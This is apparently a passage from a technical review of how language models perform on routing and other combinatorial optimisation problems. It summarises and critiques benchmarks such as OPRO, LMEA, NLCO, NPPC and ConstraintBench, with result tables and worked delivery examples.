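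Iklassov, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Guiding Exploration for Combinatorial Problems*, split the task into subtasks instead. The model is first prompted to list all possible methods for the problem, which for the TSP might include the nearest neighbour rule and Christofides' algorithm, and then to give the steps of each method. It carries out each step, or splits it further if it judges the step too hard. It then comments on its own result and revises it, and is finally prompted to combine everything into one answer. The procedure took an average of 58 model calls per instance.

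This differs from OPRO in two ways. The model writes the comments, and no outside program scores each attempt. The main results also come from GPT-4 with a code interpreter, which lets it write and run programs, so they don't show what the model can do by answering directly.

On the TSP, the reported gaps were 8.3 per cent for 5 places, 15.2 per cent for 8 and 16.1 per cent for 12. When a single plain prompt was run repeatedly and the most common answer was used, the gaps were 100, 117 and 122 per cent. Even the smaller gaps are weak results for a system that can run code, because five places allow only 12 different trips and a short program could try them all.

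The figures also don't fit the description of the test. Iklassov and colleagues say they placed the towns at random in a square with sides of 100. Two random points in such a square are about 52 apart on average, so a random trip through eight towns should be about 417 long. The method's trips through eight towns averaged 494. Dividing that by 1.152 to remove the reported gap gives an average optimum of about 429, which is longer than a random trip. The instances or the scoring must therefore differ from what the paper describes. The paper also reports a 77 per cent improvement over the plain prompt at five towns, but applying its own formula to its own average lengths gives 43 per cent. The extra steps may well have helped, but it is not possible to tell from these numbers by how much.

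### Smaller models and larger maps

Later tests of OPRO and LMEA were mostly discouraging. In *Revisiting OPRO*, Zhang, Yuan and Avestimehr (2024) first tried the line-fitting task with Llama-2-13B, an open model with 13 billion weights. In the example they print, the model returned a request for help instead of a pair of numbers, and wrote that gradient descent, a standard optimisation method, was not working.

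They then used OPRO to search for instructions that would improve answers to the GSM8K school problems, and compared the results with "Let's think step by step". OPRO's best instruction raised the accuracy of Google's Gemini Pro from 71.3 to 76.9 per cent, but lowered that of Llama-2-70B from 39.4 to 28.0 and that of Mistral 7B from 37.5 to 32.1. The smallest model, Llama-2-7B, improved though, from 24.3 to 29.8. In most of these runs the same model proposed the instructions and answered the questions used to score them, so a weak model worsened both the instructions and their scores. In the TSP, by contrast, a program measures every trip exactly. The study supports the general point that the loop needs a capable model, but it included no routing problem, so it does not show how capable a model has to be for routes.

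*DRAGON* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares both loops on TSPLIB instances with its own method, in which a model reworks small pieces of an existing trip. The only model used in this comparison was GPT-4o, which is stronger than the GPT-3.5 used in the LMEA paper but was already old by 2026.

| Instance | Method | Calls to the model | Length found | Best length | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
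| berlin52 (52 places) | LMEA | 16 | 22,985 | 7,542 | 204.8% |
| berlin52 | OPRO | 9 | 14,774 | 7,542 | 95.9% |
| rat99 (99 places) | LMEA | 19 | 6,349 | 1,211 | 424.3% |
| rat99 | OPRO | 7 | 3,207 | 1,211 | 164.9% |

Visiting the places in berlin52 in a random order gives a trip of about 30,000 on average, a gap of nearly 300 per cent. LMEA's trip was somewhat shorter, but visiting the places in the order the file lists them gives a still shorter trip of about 22,200. For 99 random points in a square, the average random trip has a gap of about 570 per cent, so the 424 per cent gap on rat99 is also much closer to chance than to a useful route.

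These runs were very short, however. Chen and colleagues allowed one hour per instance and stopped after five consecutive rounds without improvement. LMEA was designed to run for 250 generations, and its temperature rule applies only after 20 without improvement, so it could never have applied in these runs. OPRO made nine calls, little more than one round of its original procedure. Its gap of 96 per cent on berlin52 therefore reflects how well GPT-4o writes a trip almost straight away, and is little evidence of whether the loop would have improved that trip.

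The paper's summary lists OPRO as failing in every size group, because one instance without a result makes the group's average infinite. The detailed results contain valid OPRO trips for 23 of the 77 instances. Some are surprisingly good, with gaps of 3.1 per cent at 159 places and 9.3 per cent at 280, but on one 100-place instance the gap was 610 per cent, about what a random order would give. Both good results are on drilling problems, whose files often list the holes in an order that follows the layout of the board, so the model may have come close to a short route by writing the numbers in sequence.

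### How much of the work does the loop do?

Neither the OPRO nor the LMEA paper includes a control that replaces the model in the loop with a method such as 2-opt with its exchanges tried in random order. 2-opt needs no understanding of the problem and improves a trip only by measuring and selecting. With LMEA's budget of 4,000 trips, it could check all 275 exchanges of a 25-place trip more than 14 times. It would probably finish with a gap well below LMEA's 18.7 per cent on the evenly spread maps.

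*What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) kept the loop fixed and changed the model. It tested 15 models on eight tasks, including two TSP instances, one with 30 towns and one with 60. Every run started from the same 40 random trips. In each of 30 rounds, the program picked parents from the best fifth of the trips and the model wrote ten new trips, for a total of 300 proposals. The prompt contained a table of distances instead of coordinates. The scores below are averages over both TSP instances and two runs, on a scale from 0 to 100, where 100 is the best result in the study.

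| Model | Best of 12 direct answers | After round 1 | After round 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 47.3 | 43.0 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4o | 47.4 | 37.2 | 85.4 |
| Mistral 24B | 11.6 | 34.0 | 75.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 39.0 | 50.8 | 70.4 |
| Mistral Large | 19.5 | 34.5 | 58.4 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 14.8 | 34.0 | 54.1 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 16.5 | 34.0 | 49.0 |

Seven of the 15 models scored exactly 34.0 after the first round. This is probably the score of the best random starting trip, which none of these models beat in its first ten proposals. If so, the loop helped most models a lot, since for 12 of the 15 the best of 12 direct answers scored below 34. Even Llama 3.2 1B, which has only about a billion weights, made progress over 30 rounds.

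The choice of model clearly matters too, because final scores differ widely under identical selection rules. Skill at direct answering explains only part of the difference, since Mistral 24B started below Mistral Large and finished well above it. Across all the tasks, models that often improved on the parent solutions did best, but this is close to true by definition, since a run that keeps finding improvements will end with a good solution. Models that made smaller changes to the parents also tended to do better, which is more interesting because 2-opt makes small changes too. A good model in this loop seems to behave like a local search that picks its exchanges better than chance.

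Zhang and colleagues also ran an experiment that comes closer to isolating the model's contribution. They paired a model that was good at improving trips with one that was worse at it, although the two had done about equally well when answering directly. On the 60-town instance, the result got steadily worse as the weaker model wrote a larger share of the proposals. Zhang and colleagues point out that swapping models may change more than the skill at small improvements. The study also has no run with random exchanges in place of a model, so it is unclear how much of Llama 3.2 1B's rise from 34 to 54 came from selection alone. Most of the models date from 2024 or before, and current ones may propose much better changes.

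Chen and colleagues also tested a version without a model, in which a program picks pieces of the trip at random and a heuristic repairs them. On four TSPLIB instances with 51 to 14,051 places, its average gap was about 11 per cent, compared with about 9.7 per cent when GPT-4o did both jobs. The version without a model took between half a second and about two minutes per instance, and the one with GPT-4o took 16 to 33 minutes. Both started from a trip that an insertion heuristic had built, so that heuristic may account for most of the quality of either result.

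## How well do reasoning models answer without code?

In OPRO and LMEA, an outside program compares the attempts. A reasoning model can do some of this comparison itself, in the text it writes before it answers.

The first broad tests of direct answering came before reasoning models were common, and language models mostly failed them. *NPHardEval* sorted problems by theoretical difficulty and included the TSP, the knapsack problem (packing the most valuable load under a weight limit) and graph colouring. *GraphArena*, which Tang, Zhang and colleagues released in 2024, covered six combinatorial problems on graphs, which are networks of points and links. It made small graphs from large ones by keeping the points that a random walk visited most often. *Reasoning in a Combinatorial and Constrained World* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites both as finding that language models rarely solve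 such problems, but reports much better results with models from 2025.

### Forty-three problems in everyday language

The NLCO (natural-language combinatorial optimisation) benchmark covers 43 problems, including routing, scheduling, packing and choosing warehouse sites. Each problem has 50 instances in each of three size tiers, which makes 6,450 instances across the benchmark. Models must answer directly, and the prompt contains a sketch of the answer format but no solved examples.

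Jiang and colleagues set the tiers separately for each problem:

| Problem | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSP and capacitated vehicle routing (places) | 5–10 | 11–15 | 16–25 |
| Bin packing: fit items into as few boxes as possible (items) | 5–10 | 11–20 | 21–30 |
| Maximum clique: find the largest group of points that are all linked (points) | 8–12 | 13–18 | 19–25 |
| Job-shop scheduling: plan jobs that pass through several machines (jobs) | 2–5 | 6–8 | 9–12 |

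"Large" is a relative term here, since Concorde can solve instances with hundreds of places.

Most instances are small pieces of standard test problems. For the TSP, a program draws a few places at random from a TSPLIB map and rescales them to a grid from 0 to 100, and LKH computes the reference trip. GPT-5-mini then writes an everyday story around the numbers, so a vehicle routing instance may be about postal carriers with limited mailbags or about school buses. The data come as sentences, a table or one of two machine-readable formats. The model being tested therefore can't just recall a published solution, and it has to work out from the story what to minimise.

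A program checks whether each solution is feasible and whether it is as good as the reference solution. For feasible solutions, it also calculates log(1 + gap). Averaging these values gives less weight to a few very bad answers than averaging the gaps themselves would.

### Size matters more than the choice of leading model

Jiang and colleagues tested 13 models, three of them both with and without reasoning, for a total of 16 configurations. The table shows the percentage of instances with a feasible answer, then the percentage with an optimal one.

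| Model | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 98.8 / 91.6 | 97.5 / 76.8 | 95.4 / 60.9 |
| GPT-5.1 | 98.9 / 90.9 | 98.0 / 72.8 | 95.5 / 57.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, reasoning | 98.7 / 88.2 | 96.8 / 69.1 | 92.9 / 54.1 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 98.3 / 88.7 | 93.6 / 70.9 | 83.7 / 53.4 |
| o4-mini | 98.9 / 89.3 | 96.5 / 70.7 | 92.5 / 53.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98.7 / 89.0 | 96.7 / 70.4 | 93.2 / 53.0 |
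| DeepSeek-V3.2, no reasoning | 93.4 / 72.1 | 86.1 / 47.7 | 78.5 / 31.1 |
| Qwen3-14B, reasoning | 90.7 / 69.9 | 79.1 / 42.4 | 69.4 / 25.5 |
| Qwen3-14B, no reasoning | 70.4 / 38.7 | 58.1 / 17.5 | 48.9 / 7.8 |

The models in the first six rows have similar results. On large instances, their rates of optimal answers are within eight percentage points of each other, but each is more than 30 points lower than on small instances. Most of these models still gave a feasible answer more than nine times in ten. Grok 4.1 Fast did so less often, partly because the program could not read some of its answers.

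On large instances, GPT-5.1 found optimal solutions nearly as often as Gemini 3 Flash, but its other solutions were further from the optimum. The average gap, converted back from logarithms, was about 19 per cent for GPT-5.1 and 9 per cent for Gemini 3 Flash. These averages combine very different problems. In some scheduling problems the lowest possible lateness may be zero, so even a short delay is an enormous relative error.

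Many instances in NLCO's large tier are close to the 20-variable limit in the survey by Peran, Hobor and colleagues. The best models solved more than half of the tier optimally in a single answer, so that limit does not hold for reasoning models in general, though it is roughly right for routing.

All the models in NLCO date from 2025. GPT-5.1 ran at a medium reasoning setting, so 57.2 per cent may not be its best result. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have since released stronger models, which would probably do better on NLCO.

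### Routes are usually valid but seldom optimal

Results on routing are very weak, which the overall figures don't show. The paper's appendix gives scores for each problem, averaged over all 16 configurations, including the weak ones. The first number is the percentage feasible and the second is the percentage optimal.

| Problem | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSP | 97 / 21 | 93 / 16 | 91 / 5 |
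| Capacitated vehicle routing | 96 / 42 | 94 / 9 | 85 / 2 |
| TSP with time windows | 72 / 42 | 46 / 10 | 19 / 1 |
| Pickup and delivery | 69 / 40 | 49 / 7 | 34 / 0 |
| Minimum latency (lowest sum of arrival times) | 91 / 13 | 91 / 3 | 87 / 5 |
| Prize-collecting TSP (may skip places for a penalty) | 93 / 47 | 96 / 15 | 93 / 3 |
| Orienteering (most valuable stops within a travel limit) | 89 / 76 | 85 / 52 | 83 / 40 |

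These averages also limit how well the best models can have done. Even if the other 11 configurations never found an optimal trip on the large TSP instances, the five commercial models can have averaged at most about 18 per cent. By the same reasoning, they can have averaged at most about 8 per cent on large vehicle routing instances. One of the five could have done much better than that, but they cannot all have done well.

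The 21 per cent figure for small TSP instances is surprisingly low, given that they have at most ten places. The models solved capacitated vehicle routing instances of the same size twice as often, perhaps partly because a load limit splits one long trip into shorter loops, which are easier to put in order. Time windows rule out many orders, so a model that finds a valid trip has fewer alternatives to compare. The scoring could also be responsible, since some optimal trips would count as misses if the reference solver and the scoring program rounded distances differently.

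A trip can also miss the optimum by very little. The appendix gives no gaps for single problems, but an average gap can be estimated for the 11 problems whose answer is a route or a tree. Across all sizes, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash had an average gap of about 4 per cent on this group. About 60 per cent of their feasible answers were optimal, so the rest were roughly 10 per cent above the optimum on average. Farthest insertion did at least as well on the OPRO paper's maps of 10 and 20 cities, though the comparison is loose because the TSP is only one of the 11 problems.

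### Two delivery plans

Jiang and colleagues print some of DeepSeek-V3.2's working on vehicle routing instances. The model's reasoning mode was probably off, because the prompt includes a request to think step by step, which only ordinary chat models received.

In the small example, vans that each hold 100 units must deliver a total of 121 units to nine houses. The model worked out distances, grouped the houses by location and tried several orders for the longer of two routes, which cut that route from 314.9 to 275.3. The finished plan was 437.0 long. Swapping the first two stops on the longer route would have saved another 11.0, so the plan is at least 2.6 per cent longer than the shortest possible one.

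The large example has 18 houses and vans that hold 150 units. The model did much less arithmetic here. It sorted the houses into regions and settled on four routes with a total length of about 656. One van drives to the far south-west to serve just two houses, while another serves five houses in the west and has plenty of room. If the second van visited the two south-western houses after its first stop, it would carry 93 units and the plan would be about 75 shorter. The model's plan is therefore at least 13 per cent longer than the shortest possible one. The model had considered giving all seven houses to one van, but it put the two south-western houses at the end of the route, after the northern ones, and rejected the plan because of the detour.

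Both plans are feasible and look sensible. Finding the improvements takes a more systematic comparison of alternatives.

### Which kinds of problem are hardest?

Jiang and colleagues sort the 43 problems by the kind of answer they need. Six need a choice of subsets, such as the fewest fire stations that together cover a town, 11 need a route or a tree of links, and 26 need numbers or labels, such as a machine for each job. GPT-5.1 found optimal answers to 94 per cent of the subset instances, 75 per cent of those with numbers or labels and 58 per cent of those with routes or trees. Gemini 3 Flash's results followed the same order, at 95, 78 and 62 per cent. Jiang and colleagues suggest that a subset allows more local choices, while the parts of a route all have to fit together.

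The models made fewer mistakes on subsets than on routes and trees, but some of those mistakes were very large, so the order changes when the gap is the measure. GPT-5.1's average gap was about 4 per cent on routes and trees and about 10 per cent on subsets. Set partitioning, one of the subset problems, helps explain this. The solver has to divide a collection of items among weighted sets while keeping the total weight low, and the instances include single-item sets with a fixed weight of 10,000 as a last resort. A solution that uses one of these needlessly is feasible, but its total weight may be many times the optimum.

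Exact optimality is also a stricter test for some problems than for others. In the maximum clique problem, the score is the number of points in the group, and several groups may tie for the largest. Even on large clique instances, 78 per cent of answers were optimal on average over all configurations. A TSP instance with scattered places usually has only one best trip, apart from its reverse.

GPT-5.1's results also varied with the type of objective. Most of the problems minimise or maximise a sum, but eight have a "bottleneck" objective, which depends only on the worst part of the solution, such as the time when the last job finishes. GPT-5.1 found an optimal solution for 56 per cent of the bottleneck instances, compared with 77 per cent for ordinary sums and 83 per cent for objectives that add up interactions between pairs of choices. Jiang and colleagues argue that a single local error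 can do more damage when only the worst part counts.

However, six of the eight bottleneck problems involve scheduling or fitting rectangles into a strip, and these are hard for other reasons. Rules about timing, order and overlap accounted for 31.7 per cent of all infeasible answers, more than any other kind of rule. On large job-shop instances, only 44 per cent of answers were feasible and almost none were optimal.

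Two pairs of problems allow a fairer comparison of bottleneck and sum objectives. The p-median and p-centre problems both involve choosing a fixed number of sites, but p-median minimises the customers' total distance to their nearest sites, while p-centre, the bottleneck version, minimises the longest such distance. Jiang and colleagues built the instances for both in the same way. On large instances, 54 per cent of answers were optimal for p-centre and 44 per cent for p-median. In the other pair, the solver puts items in a line. On large instances, 47 per cent of answers were optimal for cutwidth, which has a bottleneck objective, and 2 per cent for linear ordering, which has a sum. These two problems also differ in other ways, and ties are more likely in cutwidth. Still, the comparisons suggest that the scheduling rules cause more of the difficulty than the bottleneck objective does.

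### Does a longer answer help?

The number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in a model's answer roughly measures the effort behind it. The clearest evidence that effort helps comes from the three models that ran both with and without reasoning.

| Large instances | Tokens, no reasoning | Optimal | Tokens, reasoning | Optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4,019 | 31.1% | 19,403 | 54.1% |
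| Nemotron 3 Nano 30B | 4,283 | 4.0% | 26,449 | 38.2% |
| Qwen3-14B | 3,328 | 7.8% | 12,351 | 25.5% |

Output length alone doesn't explain the results. MiMo-V2-Flash wrote 25,501 tokens per large instance but found optimal solutions for only 24.7 per cent of them. GPT-5.1 did better than OpenAI's older o4-mini while using about 30 per cent fewer tokens.

For each model, Jiang and colleagues also plotted the share of instances solved within a given number of tokens. The share with feasible answers rose quickly and then levelled off, while the share with optimal answers rose more slowly and levelled off much lower. They conclude that extra tokens first help the model meet the constraints and later help it improve the solution, though to a smaller extent. This fits the delivery example, where the model had a feasible plan long before it had a good one. But the curves don't show what would happen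 if a model spent longer on the same instance, because they only record how long each answer happened to be. Models tend to write more on hard instances, which they also fail more often.

Another way to use more computing time is to ask for several answers. Jiang and colleagues took up to eight answers per instance from four models running without reasoning, and had a program pick the best. Feasibility and quality both improved, mostly over the first few answers, and the stronger models stayed ahead. As in OPRO, an outside program did part of the work.

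### Making problems harder until every model fails

NLCO's largest instances have about 25 places, and at that size the best models still solve many of the other problems. *Nondeterministic Polynomial-time Problem Challenge* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025; a different group from the one behind OPRO) introduces NPPC, a benchmark with generators for 25 problems that can make any number of new instances at any size. The main experiments used 12 of the problems, with ten difficulty levels each and 90 instances per level. Every prompt included one solved example.

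NPPC doesn't require an optimal answer. For the TSP, the model gets a table of distances and a target, and has to find a trip no longer than the target, so nobody needs to know the shortest trip. The generator ensures that every instance has a solution. The TSP levels run from 5 cities to 40, with a target of 100 for the first five levels, 200 for the next four and 300 for the last.

At the highest level, nearly all models scored around 10 per cent or less on nearly all problems. This is partly by design. Yang and colleagues first chose the sizes by hand and then adjusted the levels with the help of model scores, so that success would be above 90 per cent at level 1 and below 10 per cent at level 10. The size at which each model starts to fail is more informative. The next table shows the largest size at which a model still solved at least half of the instances, for three problems:

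- 3SAT: set a number of variables to true or false so that every one of a list of three-part conditions holds.
- Vertex cover: choose a limited number of points in a graph so that every link has a chosen point on at least one end.
- Three-dimensional matching: from a list of triples, choose some that use every item in three equal sets exactly once.

| Model | 3SAT (variables) | Vertex cover (points) | Matching (items per set) |
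|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 60 | 24 | 40 |
| o3-mini | 50 | 24 | 25 |
| o1-mini | 30 | 20 | 15 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 25 | 20 | 15 |
| QwQ-32B | 20 | 16 | 15 |

Accuracy often falls steeply as instances get larger. DeepSeek-R1 solved 83 per cent of 3SAT instances with 50 variables, 64 per cent with 60 and 23 per cent with 70. On matching, its success rate fell from 91 per cent with 30 items per set to 2 per cent with 60. The main exception was Claude 3.7 Sonnet on the problem of finding a short text that contains every string on a list. It still solved 74 per cent of instances at the highest difficulty level, where no other model exceeded 13 per cent.

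Even the hardest 3SAT instances would be easy for an ordinary program. They have 80 variables and 80 conditions, and a random setting of the variables satisfies any one condition with probability 7/8. If the conditions are random, about one setting in 44,000 satisfies all 80, so a program could find a solution by guessing in well under a second. GPT-4o-mini's score of 84 per cent at the lowest level is less impressive than it looks, because with five variables and five conditions a random guess succeeds about half the time.

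Some failures also come from the limits of the test. QwQ-32B was capped at 7,500 tokens, and most of its errors on 3SAT were missing or unreadable answers because it reached the cap before finishing its working. Its success rate fell from 56 per cent with 20 variables to zero with 30, probably more because of the cap than because of a lack of ability.

Higher levels aren't always harder either. On the TSP, QwQ-32B met the target on 61 per cent of instances with 5 cities, 41 per cent with 8, 42 per cent with 10, 56 per cent with 12 and 26 per cent with 15. The difficulty of finding a trip of length 100 depends on the distances as well as the number of cities.

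### Answers get longer, then shorter

Yang and colleagues found that as problems got harder, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet first used more tokens and then fewer, even though the larger instances needed more work. The researchers take the drop as a sign that the reasoning has broken down. In some of its failed attempts, DeepSeek-R1 wrote that it had already spent a lot of time and would make "an educated guess". In others, it tried to adapt the answer from the solved example in the prompt, although the new graph had different links.

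NLCO's appendix contains a similar pattern, although every model's overall average length rises with instance size. Answers to large instances were longer than answers to medium ones for most of the 43 problems, but shorter for eight, mainly problems where the models had almost stopped finding the optimum. For seven of the eight, at most 5 per cent of the answers to large instances were optimal: the TSP, capacitated vehicle routing, pickup and delivery, minimum latency and all three kinds of shop scheduling. The figure was 16 per cent for the eighth, maximum cut, which asks for the division of a graph into two parts with the most links between them. On the TSP, the average answer grew from 12,800 tokens on small instances to 15,300 on medium ones, then fell to 14,000 on large ones. The averages for each problem combine strong and weak models, so they don't show which models cut their working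 short.

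## How do they fare on delivery routes with real constraints?

In the TSP, any ordering that includes each place once is a valid trip. Delivery problems add rules that many orderings break. A load limit rules out some ways of dividing the customers between vans. A time window, such as delivery between nine and ten, rules out some orderings because a van's arrival time at a customer depends on every earlier stop.

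### Five customers and two vans

Take a town with a square street grid, where the distance between two points is the number of blocks east or west plus the number north or south. The depot is at (0, 0), and there are two vans that hold ten parcels each.

| Customer | Position | Parcels |
|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 2) | 4 |
| B | (4, 2) | 3 |
| C | (3, −2) | 5 |
| D | (−3, 2) | 3 |
| E | (−3, −2) | 4 |

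If one van could carry all 19 parcels, the shortest round trip would be 26 blocks long (depot, E, D, A, B, C, depot). As both vans have to go out, the shortest division is by side of town, with a total of 30 blocks. But the eastern van would then carry 12 parcels. There are 15 ways to divide five customers between two vans, and only two of them respect the limit:

| Division | Loads | Length |
|---|---|---|
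| A, B, C and D, E | 12 and 7 | 16 + 14 = 30, breaks the limit |
| A, C and B, D, E | 9 and 10 | 14 + 22 = 36 |
| A, B, D and C, E | 10 and 9 | 18 + 16 = 34 |

Swapping C and D fixes the overloaded van and gives the best plan, of 34 blocks. The more obvious repair is to move one customer out of that van, but only B fits in the other one, and moving B lengthens the plan to 36 blocks. A planner who tries only single moves will miss the best plan.

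The survey *Vehicle Routing Problem Meets Large Language Models* (Xiu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) states the load limit as a rule about groups of customers. If the customers in a group S need q(S) parcels in total and a van holds Q, at least q(S)/Q routes, rounded up, must serve that group. The three eastern customers need 12 parcels, so two vans have to visit the east, whatever the order of the stops.

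Now suppose that a van covers one block a minute and that B needs its parcels within ten minutes. If the northern van goes to D, then A, then B, it reaches B after 12 minutes. If it drives the same loop in the other direction, it reaches B after six minutes, at no extra distance. But if D has the same deadline, no plan works, because both ways to divide the stops within the load limit put B and D in the same van, which can't reach the second of them before minute 12.

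A model that writes a delivery plan has to check that each customer appears exactly once across all the routes, that no van is overloaded and that every arrival falls within the customer's time window, while keeping the distance short. These checks interact, because moving one customer to another van changes the load and route length of both vans and can shift every later arrival on both routes.

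### Some limits are harder to check than others

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Guided LLM Reasoning for Error Diagnosis in Vehicle Routing Problems*, tested whether a model could find errors in routing data, without asking it to plan routes. For each type of routing problem, they planted 200 errors in the data of 20 instances. In one kind of error, a customer ordered more than a van can hold. In another, a customer was too far away for a van to make the round trip within its distance limit.

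The main tests used GPT-4.1. Without code, it found 83 to 92 per cent of the load errors, depending on the type of problem, but none of the distance or time-window errors. Finding a load error only requires comparing two numbers, while finding a distance error requires a calculation for every customer. GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4 had similar overall rates, though newer reasoning models might do these calculations much more reliably. When GPT-4.1 could write and run checking code, it found at least 90 per cent of the errors in each of the 48 types of problem.

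The detection rate without code fell from 87 per cent for problems with one type of constraint to 22 per cent for those with six. The 22 per cent figure is doubtful, because it averages two types of problem and the paper gives conflicting rates for one of them, 30.56 and 69.44 per cent. These add up to exactly 100, so one of them is probably the share of errors that the model missed. If the higher rate is correct, the average for six types of constraint is 42 per cent.

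### ConstraintBench

*ConstraintBench* (Tso, Schmittou and colleagues, 2026) tests complete plans on 20 tasks in each of ten domains: vehicle routing, facility location, production mix, order fulfilment, job-shop scheduling, shift scheduling, portfolio optimisation, bin packing, project planning and crew assignment. A language model with tools wrote each scenario from a random combination of details such as industry, company size and region. The researchers kept a task only if the Gurobi solver could find a solution and prove it optimal.

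The tested models saw only the story and the required answer format. They had one attempt, with up to 64,000 tokens and no solver. A separate program checked every constraint and recalculated the cost or profit from the model's decisions. An answer counted as optimal if it was feasible and within 0.1 per cent of Gurobi's result. Missing and unreadable answers counted as infeasible.

| Model | All tasks, feasible | All tasks, optimal | Routing, feasible | Routing, optimal |
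|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-pro | 65.0% | 30.5% | 65% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64.0% | 21.0% | 80% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 50.5% | 12.5% | 10% | 0% |
| o4-mini | 50.5% | 8.5% | 75% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49.0% | 21.5% | 10% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 44.5% | 8.5% | 10% | 0% |

The three OpenAI models produced 44 of the 50 feasible routing plans, and the other three models produced two each. A difference in routing skill seems unlikely to explain the whole gap, since Claude and Gemini models did about as well as OpenAI's on NLCO. The models may have handled the answer format or one particular rule differently. Claude Opus 4.6 also failed to give a readable answer on 13 of the 200 tasks. Across the six models, most such failures came from running out of tokens. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since released newer models.

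The feasible plans were clearly longer than necessary, and the strict threshold is not the reason:

| Domain | Feasible answers (of 120) | Within 0.1% | Within 1% | Within 5% | Median gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shift scheduling | 85 | 51 | 62 | 80 | 0.00% |
| Production mix | 100 | 68 | 87 | 96 | 0.03% |
| Job-shop scheduling | 92 | 41 | 41 | 64 | 1.32% |
| Facility location | 102 | 0 | 2 | 28 | 9.41% |
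| Vehicle routing | 50 | 0 | 3 | 20 | 9.85% |

In production mix, where the model decides how many units of each product to make, the constraints are fairly independent, so a sensible choice for one product seldom spoils the rest of the plan. In routing, a poor division of the customers makes every later decision worse. Tso and colleagues suggest that finding short routes that meet time windows requires a systematic search, which a model writing its answer word by word does not carry out. They do not say how many customers the routing tasks have, so it is hard to compare the 9.85 per cent gap with results from other studies.

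The scoring may partly explain the facility location result. The paper's formulation lets Gurobi split a customer's demand between several sites, while the sample prompt requires exactly one site to serve each customer. If the benchmark used both as printed, Gurobi's solution could be cheaper than any answer the model was allowed to give.

Tso and colleagues conclude that finding a feasible answer is the main difficulty, and finding a good one is a lesser problem. This conclusion fits the whole benchmark better than it fits routing. Project planning, crew assignment and bin packing account for four-fifths of the 4,314 constraint violations. In project planning, all six models made tasks too short on nearly every instance, and in bin packing they often referred to bins that did not exist. Mistakes shared by every model may be partly due to how the problems were worded.

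The models also misstated the cost or profit of their own answers on 20 to 34 of the 200 tasks. GPT-5.2-pro once gave a figure 2.3 times the true value. A system that compares routes using the model's own figures could therefore keep a worse one.

### Two experiments in the routing survey

Xiu and colleagues compared 12 methods on random CVRP instances with 20 to 500 customers. Gaps are relative to solutions from PyVRP, a specialised heuristic solver, not to proven optima. The table shows nine of the methods.

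| Method | 20 customers | 50 | 100 | 200 | 500 | Time at 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PyVRP (reference) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 733 s |
| OR-Tools | 4.5% | 8.4% | 9.6% | 9.9% | 8.9% | 60 s |
| RouteFinder (neural network trained on routing) | 2.2% | 1.2% | 1.1% | 3.3% | 11.7% | 4 s |
| From Words to Routes | 21.9% | 30.9% | 45.0% | 55.6% | none | 259 s |
| ReEvo | 13.9% | 23.3% | 31.3% | 40.7% | 43.8% | 503 s |
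| HeurAgenix | 27.2% | 27.4% | 32.4% | 35.0% | 29.5% | 1,600 s |
| G-LNS | 5.8% | 8.4% | 12.9% | 16.8% | 10.3% | 211 s |
| HeuriGym | 3.5% | 3.7% | 3.6% | 5.1% | 3.7% | 9 s |
| NCO-LLMs (neural solver guided by a language model) | 18.5% | 4.0% | 0.9% | 1.0% | 1.2% | 3 s |

The gaps of 22 to 56 per cent for From Words to Routes measure the quality of generated programs. A later version of the original paper, Huang, Shi and Sukhatme (2024), *Can Large Language Models Solve Robot Routing?*, describes a model that writes Python programs, which then compute the routes. The running times support this, because they exclude the time spent waiting for the language model and would be almost zero if the model had written the routes itself. The survey instead describes the method as one in which the model writes the routes itself, and takes its growing gap as evidence that direct answering is fragile.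 None of the methods in the table is a clear test of direct answering.

In the second experiment, nine models again wrote code, this time heuristics for six kinds of routing problem with 50 customers each, using HeuriGym's cycle of running and revising the program. Xiu and colleagues tested the programs on 64 new instances of each kind. There is no reference solution, so the table gives the average plan length for five of the models.

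| Model | Load limit only | Split deliveries | Pickups after deliveries | Time windows | Route-length limit | No return to depot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 666 | 661 | 632 | 1,032 | 667 | 420 |
| DeepSeek-V4-pro | 695 | 712 | 758 | 1,065 | 694 | 435 |
| Qwen3.7-plus | 692 | 743 | 836 | 1,081 | 696 | 433 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 770 | 804 | 856 | 1,350 | 892 | 477 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 1,912 | 830 | none | 1,590 | 895 | 625 |

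GPT-5.5's programs produced the shortest plans for all six problems, but took between 130 and 619 seconds to run. The programs from Qwen3.7-plus took between 2 and 22 seconds, and when the only constraint was a load limit, their plans were just 4 per cent longer than GPT-5.5's. Two small models each failed in all ten attempts to write a valid program for one of the harder problems. Qwen3.5-9B failed on the problem with pickups, and DeepSeek-R1-14B failed on the one with time windows.

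Allowing split deliveries, where two vans can share a customer's order, can't make the best plan longer, because a planner can always ignore the option. Yet seven of the nine models did worse on these instances than on those with only a load limit. The two sets of instances may differ, but the extra freedom often seems to have led to a worse program.

### Prompts matched to the problem

In *Constraint-aware path planning from natural language instructions using large language models*, Shim and Wei (2026) had a model write the routes itself. Their system first compares a user's request with a library of problem types. If one matches, the system fills in a structured prompt with the coordinates, a table of distances, the constraints and a strict answer format. If none does, the model writes such a prompt itself, using one example from the library. The model then proposes a route, revises it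 if a check finds a broken rule, and looks for shorter ones.

The tests covered the plain TSP, multi-day trips from one base, trips with a different base each day, and a mixed group of other constraints. The printed examples have ten cities. The numerical results come from GPT-4 Turbo, which is several generations old. In 800 runs, checking raised the share of valid routes from 85.6 to 95.4 per cent. Repeated attempts shortened the average route by 5 to 9 per cent, depending on the type of problem.

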